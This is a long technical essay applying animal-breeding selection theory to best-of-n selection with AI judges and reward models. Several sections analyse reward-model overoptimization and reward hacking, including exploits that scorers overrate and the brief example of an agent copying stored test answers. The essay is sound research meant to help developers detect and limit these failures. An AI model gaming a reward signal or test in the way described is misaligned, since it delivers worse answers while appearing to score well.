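Developers usually validate a judge on a broad collection of answers and then use it on a narrow one. This can mislead them even without an early filter. In a 2026 audit by Landesberg, the correlation between a judge's scores and the labels was 0.47 over the whole collection but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These shares imply that agreement about answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47, and agreement about prompts contributes the rest. The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Afrin and Shihab cite the audit as evidence that overall correlation greatly overstates a judge's value for choosing within a prompt.

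Restricting the comparison to one prompt differs from filtering on quality, but both remove variation that the judge could easily detect. When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly, it was right 66% of the time when the labels were close and 94% when they were far apart. When the judge scored answers one at a time, 60% of the pairs tied. Direct comparison cut ties to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%. However, the 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones that inflate these figures, and the benefit was less dependable in stricter tests with four answers. A coarse score may therefore work well enough for discarding weak answers but poorly for choosing among the rest.

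An early filter adds a second gap between how a later judge performs in validation and how it performs in use. The size of this gap depends on how closely the judge resembles the filter. Suppose a pipeline keeps the best quarter of answers on signal B, and the developer must choose between two judges for the next stage. The first has the same error variance as B, and its errors correlate with B's at 0.8. The second has twice that error variance, but its errors are independent of B's.

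| Second judge | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on survivors, alone | Accuracy on survivors, combined with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to B | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Noisier but independent | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The first judge would do much better than the second in validation on unfiltered answers. But the second is slightly better on the filtered answers that the judge will actually score, and much better if the system also keeps the scores on B.

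To predict how much the second stage will add, a developer needs to know how accurate its signal is among answers to the same prompt that passed the filter. Setting weights or deciding whether to use a signal at all requires labelled examples of both accepted and rejected answers, or at least every score the filter used. A running pipeline doesn't collect this data, because the later judge never scores rejected answers. Sending a small random sample of rejected answers through the later stages and having someone check them would supply the comparison group that the breeders lacked.

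## What happens when the weights are uncertain

A combined index is the best rule only if the selector knows the right weights, and in practice nobody does. A selector estimates the covariances from a limited number of checked candidates, so the weights contain random error, which checking more candidates reduces. If the goal has several parts, the value of each part is a judgment, and more data won't correct a bad one. Index theory treats these values as known constants, but Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa point out that this assumption rarely holds.

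### Weights fitted to a small sample

Cochran's 1951 paper on selection also shows how much accuracy an index loses when its covariances are estimated. In one example, the best possible index of four measurements has an accuracy of 0.60. If a breeder fits the weights to only ten cases, the expected accuracy on new candidates is about 0.38, so a single measurement with an accuracy of 0.40 would do better. Gain is proportional to accuracy, so the breeder loses more than a third of the possible gain.

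A geometric argument shows where the loss comes from. Replace the k signals with k uncorrelated combinations of them, each with variance 1. The correct weights then form an arrow in k dimensions, and if true quality also has variance 1, the arrow's length is the attainable accuracy R. Fitting the weights to N labelled answers adds a random error in every direction. An error along the arrow is harmless, because it multiplies all the weights by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. Errors in the other k − 1 directions tilt the arrow, and a tilted index loses accuracy. Each of these errors has a variance of about (1 − R²)/(N − k − 2), which gives

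**expected accuracy ≈ R / √(1 + (k − 1) × (1 − R²) / ((N − k − 2) × R²))**

For Cochran's example, the formula gives 0.39. In the formula, the loss grows with the number of signals because each one adds a direction in which the weights can be wrong. The loss shrinks as R rises because the arrow is longer and less unexplained variation disturbs the fit.

The next table shows how many labelled answers a five-signal index needs to keep at least 95% of its accuracy on average. The figures come from an exact calculation under the normal model.

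| Attainable accuracy | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 396 |
| 0.5 | 123 |
| 0.6 | 76 |
| 0.7 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 29 |

With an attainable accuracy of 0.6, ten signals would need about 160 labelled answers and 33 signals about 560. These numbers assume all the answers compete with each other. If they come from different prompts, the developer has to subtract each prompt's average first, which uses one answer's worth of information per prompt. With four answers per prompt, the requirement of 76 labels rises to 100, spread over 25 prompts.

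Fitted weights are also worth using only if they outperform simpler ones. For signals A and B, adding the standardized scores gives an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the best index. A developer would need about 18 labelled answers for fitted weights to do better than this sum on average. If the signals were interchangeable, equal weights would be best and fitting could only reduce accuracy.

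### Dropping traits and shrinking weights

The simplest remedy is to leave weak signals out, but the data used for fitting don't reliably show which signals are weak. *Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices* (Sales and Hill, 1976) analyses the case of a breeder who wants to improve one trait and considers adding a second to the index. If the second trait is useless, the real loss from adding it equals the predicted benefit, so an index predicted to give 3% more gain will give about 3% less. Whether or not the second trait is useful, the loss from poor estimates is roughly a quarter of the squared relative error of the main trait's heritability estimate. A standard error equal to 40% of the estimate therefore reduces the gain by about 4%.

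A breeder can also ignore the covariances and use the base index, which weights each trait by its economic value alone. *Impact of Errors of Estimating Multivariate Genetic Parameters on Selection Efficiency* (Kumar, Burdon and Garrick, 2000) compared this with the fitted index in simulations of two to four traits. The base index achieved 82.9% of the attainable gain at every sample size, because its weights don't depend on the sample. The fitted index achieved 70.9% when the breeder had measured 25 families of 15 animals or trees, and 95.3% with 200 families.

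A compromise did better than either. Kumar and colleagues took a weighted average of the fitted weights and the economic values, and looked for the mixture that gave the highest gain:

| Families measured | Best share for the fitted weights | Average improvement over fitted weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 75% | 17.7% |
| 100 | 84% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 91% | 2.3% |

The best share to give the fitted weights was smaller with more traits. For 25 families, it was 74% with two traits and 58% with four, as we would expect from the geometric argument.

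These improvements are somewhat optimistic, because Kumar and colleagues used the true covariances in their simulation to find the best mixture and assumed that the economic values were exactly right. A real breeder sees only the predicted gain, which in the simulation fell steadily as the mixture moved away from the fitted weights, even where the real gain was rising. When Kumar and colleagues set the share from the sample size alone, the benefit was smaller.

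An older method corrects the covariances instead of the weights. Hayes and Hill (1980), in *Reducing Sampling Errors in Constructing Genetic Selection Indices*, called it bending. Some combinations of traits are more heritable than others, and sampling error exaggerates the differences, so the fitted index favours combinations that look heritable partly by luck. In small samples, a combination can even seem to have negative heritability, which is impossible. Bending pulls the estimated heritabilities towards their average. Complete bending makes them equal, and the index then weights each trait by its economic value alone.

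In one of Kumar and colleagues' cases, with three traits and 50 families, the best degree of bending achieved 83.5% of the attainable gain, the best mixture of weights achieved 85.6%, and a standard degree of bending, chosen from the sample size, achieved 78.2%. Later methods build the correction into the estimation. Meyer (2011), in *Performance of penalized maximum likelihood in estimation of genetic covariances matrices*, found that penalizing extreme estimates brought them substantially closer to the true values in small and moderate samples.

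### Wrong judgments of value

Breeders often have to guess economic weights because prices change, costs differ between farms, and improvements reach commercial herds years after the breeder has chosen the weights. In *The effect of errors in the economic weights*, Vandepitte and Hazel (1977) tested how much wrong guesses matter, using a selection index for pigs.

Vandepitte and Hazel found that changing any one economic weight by 50% in either direction reduced the real gain by less than 1%. When they added random errors to all the weights at once, with a standard deviation of half of each weight, the average loss was at most 2.6%. Doubling the errors raised it to about 15%. The worst single error reduced the gain by 76%. It reversed the sign of the weight on feed efficiency without changing its size, so the index selected against a trait the breeder wanted. Vandepitte and Hazel cautioned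 that the results depend on the traits in their example.

The loss is small near the right weights because it grows roughly with the square of the error. But a small loss in the total can hide a large change in its parts. Take two equally valuable qualities that a developer can measure exactly, and suppose the developer mistakenly gives the first twice the weight of the second:

| Correlation between the qualities | Total gain lost | Second quality's gain lost |
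|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 37% |
| −0.5 | 13% | 100% |

If helpfulness and safety correlate at −0.5, doubling the weight on helpfulness removes all the improvement in safety. Brascamp (1978), in *Sensitivity of Overall Economic Gain and Correlated Responses to Variation*, found the same pattern in the Dutch pig-breeding scheme. Wrong economic weights had a small effect on the total economic gain, but the contributions of the individual traits varied considerably. The breeders' reassuring results therefore apply to a developer who cares only about the total.

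### Cut-offs contain weights too

Uncertain weights affect minimum standards as well as the index. Minimum standards let a selector avoid stating an exchange rate between qualities, but the best cut-offs depend on the same values and covariances as the index. In *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling*, Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021) compared an index with optimal rather than arbitrary cut-offs.

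Any set of cut-offs implies a set of weights, whether or not the developer has considered them. Under the equal-lead rule, the best cut-offs on two uncorrelated signals give survivors an equally valuable lead on each. Passing 30% of answers on one signal and 80% on the other is therefore best only if the first signal is about 1.9 times as important as the second.

Wrong implied weights can also do more harm than wrong explicit weights. Suppose one signal is three times as important as the other and the selector keeps 20% of a large pool.

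| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| Index with the correct weights | 4.43 |
| Best cut-offs | 4.22 |
| Index with equal weights | 3.96 |
| Equal cut-offs, each passing 45% | 3.54 |

Someone who weights the signals equally because they don't know which matters more gains 12% more with an index than with cut-offs. An external limit, such as a drug's maximum safe dose, is different because the developer knows where quality collapses.

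Breeders have also tried indices that need no economic values. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa describe one that takes its weights from the traits' heritabilities and covariances. This index favours the traits parents pass on most reliably, which may not be the ones the breeder values most.

### Fitted and equal weights for AI judges

The same trade-off appears when developers combine reward models and language-model judges. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 such models and judges to choose among 100 answers per question. Weights fitted to all the labels chose a correct answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average did. This comparison overstates the benefit of fitting, because the team tested the weights on the same answers it had used to fit them. When the team fitted the weights to only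 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average, which is more than fitting had gained.

In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same collection of answers, fitting the weights by logistic regression to labels for 5% of the questions. One set of answers came from a model with 70 billion parameters and the other from a model with 8 billion. Smaller judges scored the second set. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

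| Benchmark | Plain average, 70B | Fitted weights, 70B | Plain average, 8B | Fitted weights, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60.1 | 69.3 | 37.8 | 35.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 63.3 | 38.4 | 34.3 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 75.2 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 92.4 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| MMLU Pro | 87.0 | 91.8 | 67.2 | 65.2 |

Fitted weights won all five comparisons with the larger model and lost four of five with the smaller one. Cochran's analysis would predict this if the smaller judges had a lower attainable accuracy. The 2,500 labelled answers on MATH500 provide less information than their number suggests, because they came from only 25 questions, and a judge that misreads a question may misjudge many of the answers to it.

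Equal weights also did well where theory favours them. On problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Lee and colleagues used nine judges with similar accuracy and nearly independent errors. Selecting by the plain average solved 63.8% of the problems, compared with 60.2% for fitted weights. The difference is only four or five of the 123 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. Fitted weights did better on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. They reached 53.4%, while the plain average reached 51.4%, slightly below the 52.1% for a random choice.

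### Estimating weights from agreement

Some methods reduce the need for labels by using the judges' agreement with each other. If three judges' errors are independent, any correlation between their scores comes from true quality, and the first judge's squared accuracy is

**r₁² = ρ₁₂ × ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃**

where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between judges 1 and 2, and so on. Weaver, the method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose, applies this idea to yes-or-no verdicts. It chose a correct answer for 87.7% of questions on average across four benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for a single unselected answer.

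Such methods can go wrong when judges share errors. Suppose three judges each have an accuracy of 0.50, but the first two share errors that raise their correlation from 0.25 to 0.50. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 0.71 for those two and 0.35 for the third. Weights based on these estimates count each of the first two about 3.5 times as much as the third, although the best index would give the third judge about 33% more weight than either of the others. In Lee and colleagues' tests, weights that assumed independence chose worse answers than a plain average in seven of ten settings.

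FUSE, the paper's own method, first converts the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, with cut-offs that make the judges' pattern of agreement look as much as possible like that of independent judges. It used no labels and beat the plain average in all ten settings. Like any method that uses only the scores, it can't detect an error that affects every judge alike.

A few labels may be more useful for removing bad judges than for setting exact weights. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had a language model write many small programs to check room layouts and posters, and had a person label about ten examples per task. The Weaver method failed until the team used these labels to discard unreliable programs. It then generally combined the remaining programs better than a majority vote, logistic regression or the single best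 program. Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised Weaver's average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% by dropping judges that gave nearly every answer the same verdict.

The evidence for dropping a judge should come from the task at hand. Saad-Falcon and colleagues solved 75.4% of MATH500 by averaging the ten reward models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, less than the 78.0% for one unselected answer. Lee and colleagues solved 92.4% by averaging the full set of judges. Labels from another task can also distort the weights. On a mixture of five benchmarks with the smaller model, Weaver was 2.9 points worse than the plain average when the labels came from all five, and 5.8 points worse when they came from GPQA alone.

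With few labels, a developer can copy the breeders' compromise by starting from the plain average of standardized scores and moving part of the way towards fitted weights. The developer should decide how far to move by checking results on prompts not used for fitting. The fully fitted weights will usually look best on the prompts used to fit them, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' predicted gains, even when they are not the best.

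## When stronger selection makes true quality fall

Poor weights reduce the gain from an index, but choosing from more candidates still raises expected quality as long as scores and quality are jointly normal and positively correlated. If a developer scores more answers in the same way and the true quality of the chosen answer falls by more than chance can explain, the normal model must be wrong for that scorer.

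### Overoptimization measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used each smaller model to pick the best of n answers. As n grew, the smaller models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and later fell.

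They described the curve using d, the square root of a standard measure of how far selection moves the answers away from the original model's usual output. For best-of-n,

**d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n**

**true reward = d × (α − β × d)**

where α and β depend on the reward model. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on up to 60,000 answers per prompt. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak is at n = 16, for example, choosing from about 4,200 answers is no better than taking one at random.

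Selection intensity is close to 1.3 × d for any n between 4 and 1,000, so the term α × d behaves like the breeder's equation, and β measures the departure from it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, but true reward peaked at almost the same d whether the answering model had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues suspected that strong selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top-scoring answer of ten was "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. The top-scoring answer of 100 was a description of a tornado. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge, but its true reward was −0.34.

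### How the limit depends on training data

More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how far a developer can safely select with a given amount of preference data. They found that the best gain grows roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. The √(ln M) formula also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

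Their theory gives an upper limit for normal rewards:

**gain ≤ σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM))**

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. No selection method can exceed this limit, because the comparisons contain limited information about which answers are good. So d² should grow at the same rate as ln(pM). A smaller d wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. More data helps slowly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 25%.

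The limit alone implies that quality levels off, not that it falls. To show that a gain of this order is possible, Aouad and colleagues use a scorer that gives each answer its expected quality given the comparisons. By Cochran's theorem, adding candidates can't make such a scorer do worse, but this guarantee doesn't extend to trained reward models.

### The top of the score range

As n grows, best-of-n depends increasingly on a small part of the scorer's range. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of all possible answers almost half the time. Gui and colleagues make this exact. Let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. Then

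**expected quality of the winner = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du**

with the integral running from 0 to 1. They prove that the curve of quality against n cannot have more turning points than Q. If quality falls as n increases, Q must therefore bend down somewhere.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim, that expected quality changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. This is true if Q itself changes direction only once, but not in general. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 50% and 99% and for the top 0.01%, and 0 elsewhere. Expected quality is then 0.49 for one answer, 0.92 for the best of eight, 0.10 for the best of 1,000 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000. A developer who sees quality start to fall usually has good reason to stop, but can't be certain that there isn't a higher peak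 later.

### Errors with heavy tails

Occasional very large errors in a signal can make true quality fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose that signal B works as before on 99% of answers, but on a random 1% its error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. These large errors are independent of quality and as likely to lower a score as to raise it. The next table shows the expected quality of an answer at each score.

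| Score above average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Up to a score of about 4, an answer probably scored well because it is fairly good and had some ordinary luck. A score of 7 would require an extraordinary combination of quality and luck, so a gross error is a far more likely explanation. Such an answer is probably about average. The effect on best-of-n is severe:

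| Candidates | Gain with normal errors only | Gain with 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.24 |

The contaminated signal has an overall accuracy of 0.58. At that accuracy, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 1.9 from 1,000 candidates, nearly eight times the actual gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that error is independent of quality and consider answers whose score exceeds some threshold. If error has a much heavier tail than quality, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of quality, the average quality of these answers returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, their average quality grows without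 limit.

Gui and colleagues show that when quality is bounded and error is independent of it, best-of-n with normal errors approaches the best possible quality as n grows. Errors whose tails shrink exponentially are a middle case, where quality levels off above the average. With tails heavier than exponential, quality eventually returns to that of a random answer, but this can take a very large n. In their simulations with the heaviest tails, quality fell within 512 candidates at every correlation they tried. With tails only slightly heavier than normal, it was still rising at 512.

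Training can suffer more from heavy tails than reranking does. Kwa and colleagues show that a trained model can in theory reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the original model and no more useful, because it needs to produce an extreme answer only very rarely. With best-of-n, the winner's true quality can still fall, but *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe failure Kwa and colleagues describe for a broad class of rewards, since its average score can grow only as a power of ln n.

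It is unclear how often real reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. On random text, one model's scores looked normal and the other's were ambiguous. They tested only one of the models on answers written by a language model, and its scores looked roughly normal. They concluded that the falls in true quality in the 2022 experiments probably happened because error depended on quality.

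### Wrong answers with widely spread scores

Even normally distributed errors can make true quality fall if their size varies with quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but middling answers get all the highest scores because only they can have large errors.

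Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this to tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal curve, with the right answers higher on average but the wrong ones more spread out. With few candidates, the difference in averages matters most and selection helps. With many, the wrong answers' larger spread produces the top score. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

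**n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))**

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 7 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. The crossing point is approximate, and accuracy may peak at a different n. A small error in estimating the standard deviations changes the result greatly.

Ordinary measures of accuracy can miss this problem. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues where low-quality answers had the noisiest scores, true quality fell as n increased, even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

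### Exploits that appear once in a thousand answers

A scorer can also have a specific flaw that a few answers trigger, such as always rewarding a certain phrase. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers the flaw and scores above every ordinary answer, but its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. Signal B scores all the other answers normally.

| Candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected quality of the winner |
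|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.43 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.42 |
| 4,000 | 98% | −1.92 |

With four candidates, the exploit lowers quality by about 0.01, too little for an ordinary test to detect. With 4,000, the exploit is almost always selected. Quality peaks at around 70 candidates, long before a typical pool contains an exploit, because each additional candidate adds little quality but just as much risk as earlier ones.

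*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a similar case with five possible outputs. The highest-scoring output has a true reward of 0.10, and the model produces it 0.5% of the time. Another overrated output appears 3.5% of the time. True reward starts at 0.31 and peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates. By 100 candidates, it has fallen slightly below its starting level, and it continues to fall towards 0.10 as more are added.

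Checking a random sample of answers is a poor way to find such flaws. If one answer in a thousand contains an exploit, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A developer who checks the winners of best-of-1,000 on several prompts will find exploits in about 63% of those winners. For the same reason, a good result at one n doesn't show that a larger n is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting a share δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

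In tests on real reward models, they found few failures at the top of the score range, all of them in code generation. The tests used public collections covering five tasks and several answering and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, which is too few to reveal a one-in-a-thousand exploit. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, they hid the question from one reward model so that it saw only the answer. The share of correct choices then peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. No reward model that saw the questions showed a clear fall.

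### Rejecting the highest scores

By Cochran's theorem, the best choice is the candidate with the highest expected quality given its score. That is the candidate with the highest score only if expected quality always rises with the score. In the example with gross errors, expected quality peaks at a score of about 4.3, so an answer that scores 4 is a better choice than one that scores 7. Under this rule, more candidates would again do no harm, and a selector would gain 1.58 from 64 candidates, 1.80 from 256 and 1.88 from 1,000.

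To apply the rule directly, a developer needs to know where the curve bends, which requires checked answers with very high scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead use a signal that needs no checked answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so its prediction error shows where the reward model may be unreliable. Each answer's score becomes

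**reward − λ × prediction error**

This is an index with a negative weight on unfamiliarity, much as breeders subtract a measurement that correlates with error. The team tested it with a 3-billion-parameter answering model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the network only on answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. Each cell shows the percentage of correct choices at the best n, then at n = 512.

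| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer worked best, so adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. The main tests used a single weak reward model, and the method may help less with a better one. It can also penalize an answer that differs from the rest because it is much better.

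The strength of the penalty mattered, but it did not need precise tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was between 80% and 81% when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight, and 72.5% when it had 20%. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's own worked much less well, with an accuracy of 74.9% at best.

Another approach is to select less strongly. Soft best-of-n chooses each answer with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a small λ gives a nearly random choice and a large one gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, uses answers with known true rewards to find the selection strength at which true quality peaks. In their experiments, it found the peak for best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

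Softening can backfire if it uses raw scores. Suppose the exploit in the exploit example scores 6 above the average. Soft selection from a very large pool with λ = 1.25 gives ordinary answers the same gain as best-of-16, but it picks an exploit about 27% of the time, compared with 1.6% for best-of-16, because the exponential gives extreme scores so much weight. Using ranks instead of raw scores limits this effect.

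The simplest remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues used half of their checked answers to estimate whether quality fell among the top scores, set a cap where it did, and tested the cap on the other half. The cap was competitive with a rank-based soft best-of-n. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no checked answers. It fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the right answers. That assumption fails if a reward model systematically prefers wrong answers, which is when the rule is most needed.

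### When a first filter removes exploits

Whether an early filter helps depends on how often exploits pass it compared with ordinary answers. If the filter has the same flaw as the final judge, exploits pass every time. Keeping the quarter of answers that the filter scores highest then raises the share of exploits from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000.

Suppose a developer can make only 1,000 calls to the final judge. If the judge scores 1,000 unfiltered answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an exploit. If the developer instead generates 4,000 answers and sends the best 1,000 to the judge, the chance rises to 98%. Filtering is no worse than having the final judge score all 4,000, but it lets the developer use the larger pool within the same limit, which increases exposure to exploits. Adding more judges with the same flaw doesn't help.

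A filter with different weaknesses can remove most exploits. If it catches 99% of them, the chance that a pool of 4,000 answers still contains one falls from 98% to about 4%. Even if the filter rejects half of the ordinary answers at random, the gain among ordinary answers falls by only about 5%. Wahi points out that blocking an exploit can be more direct than discouraging it. For example, an AI agent can't copy the stored answers to a test if it has no access to them.

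When the flaw is only in the first signal, staged selection can be safer than the usual index. Suppose an exploit scores 20 above the average on signal A but 2 below it on signal B. The earlier index, (A + 3B)/7, gives it 2.0, and only about one in 250 ordinary answers scores higher. If the developer uses A only as a filter and then ranks the remaining answers on B, the exploit passes the filter but has almost no chance of being selected. In the earlier calculation, ignoring A at the last stage reduced the gain by only 0.03, a small loss in exchange for protection against this kind of flaw.

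A combined score can give the same protection if it limits how much A can contribute. The index that works best when errors are normally distributed gives A the same weight however extreme its score. A correct estimate of expected quality would discount a very high A score paired with a low B score, because that combination suggests an error. Developers who lack the checked answers needed to learn that pattern can cap A's influence simply by using it only as a pass mark.

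## What happens over repeated rounds of selection

When a reranking system picks an exploit, one user gets a bad answer, but the answering model doesn't change, so the mistake doesn't carry over to the next prompt. Some developers train a model on its own highest-scoring answers, or let it edit its own instructions and keep the edits that raise its score. Each round then starts from what the previous round selected, much as in breeding over generations. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation may spoil just one.

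### Why later rounds gain less

Selected parents are more alike than the candidates they were chosen from, so their offspring also vary less and the next round has less variation to select on. M. G. Bulmer analysed this loss in 1971, and breeders call it the Bulmer effect.

*Emerging issues in genomic selection* illustrates part of the cause with two genes, each with a good version that adds one unit to a trait. At first, the population is split equally among individuals with neither good version, only the first, only the second, and both. Suppose that individuals with neither leave half as many offspring as average, and those with both leave 50% more than average. Each good version then rises from 50% to 62.5% of the population. If the two were still independent, 39% of individuals would have both, but only 37.5% do. A good version of one gene now occurs slightly more often with a poor version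 of the other, which makes individuals' trait totals more alike.

Reproduction restores some of the variation. In an unselected population, about half the genetic variance among offspring comes from differences between families, and the other half comes from the random reshuffling of each parent's genes. Selection shrinks only the differences between families. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, use this to work out how far the variance of a DNA-based score falls. Let V₀ be its variance before any selection, V its variance in the current generation, and c the share that selection removes, as in Pearson's formulas. Then

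**next generation's variance = ½ × (1 − c) × V + ½ × V₀**

The variance V stops changing when it reaches V₀ / (1 + c). Gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so the gain per round settles at 1/√(1 + c) times its initial value. For a breeder who keeps 5% of the animals, c is 0.86 and the gain per round falls by 27% within a few generations.

The fall is 27% however accurate the DNA score was at first. It is only 14% if the breeder selects on each animal's own record and the trait has a heritability of 0.25. When both methods start with an accuracy of 0.50, the DNA score's accuracy drops to 0.39 and the record's to 0.47. The DNA score captures some of the genetic variation exactly and misses the rest, so selection quickly uses up the part it captures.

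In *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020) estimated that the females of a dairy sheep breed had lost about 13% of their genetic variance, about 10% to the Bulmer effect and about 3% to drift. Drift is the loss that occurs as the animals in a limited population become more closely related.

Training a language model on its own answers has no step that restores variation the way the reshuffling of genes does in breeding. Suppose a developer keeps the best tenth of a model's answers, trains the model until it produces answers exactly like those, and repeats. If the scorer always gives the same answer the same score, the second round keeps the best 1% of what the original model would have written, and the third keeps the best 0.1%, as a single, much stricter round would.

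The next table shows average true quality after each round of selection on signal B. The last two columns include the one-in-a-thousand exploit from earlier, which outscores every other answer but has a true quality of −2.

| Round | Share of the original answers kept | Quality without exploits | Share of exploits | Quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.24 | 1% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.88 | 10% | 1.52 |
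| 3 | 0.1% | 2.38 | 100% | −2.00 |

Without exploits, the second round adds about half as much quality as the first. By the end of the third, the variance of the scores has fallen by 93%, but the variance of true quality has fallen by only 47%. Signal B no longer separates most of the answers, although they still differ considerably in quality, so a scorer with different errors could improve quality further. With exploits, quality is still rising after the second round, but then the exploit takes over completely.

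Real training doesn't copy a set of answers this exactly. A model may learn a general pattern and write better answers than any it was trained on, and a developer can add variety with new prompts or answers from other models. A model can also lose rare kinds of answer by chance, much as a small herd loses genes. The table is therefore a poor guide to how fast a real system would decline, but the same mechanism can operate whenever a scorer makes the same errors every time and a model learns from the answers the scorer picks.

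### Milk yield and fertility

In the earlier example, selecting for helpfulness lowered safety because the two were negatively correlated. Breeders call this side effect a correlated response. Over repeated rounds of selection, such losses can accumulate for as long as the developer doesn't measure them.

American dairy cattle are the best-known case. Between 1964 and 2004, when milk production was the main target of selection, annual yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg, but cows took about 30 days longer to conceive (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019, *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*).

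Changes in feeding or housing are unlikely to be the main cause. The University of Minnesota has kept a line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, under the same conditions as a line selected for milk. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' DNA and estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the genome, including 198 genes with known roles in fertility. In the affected regions, effects on milk yield and fertility were more strongly opposed than in the genome as a whole.

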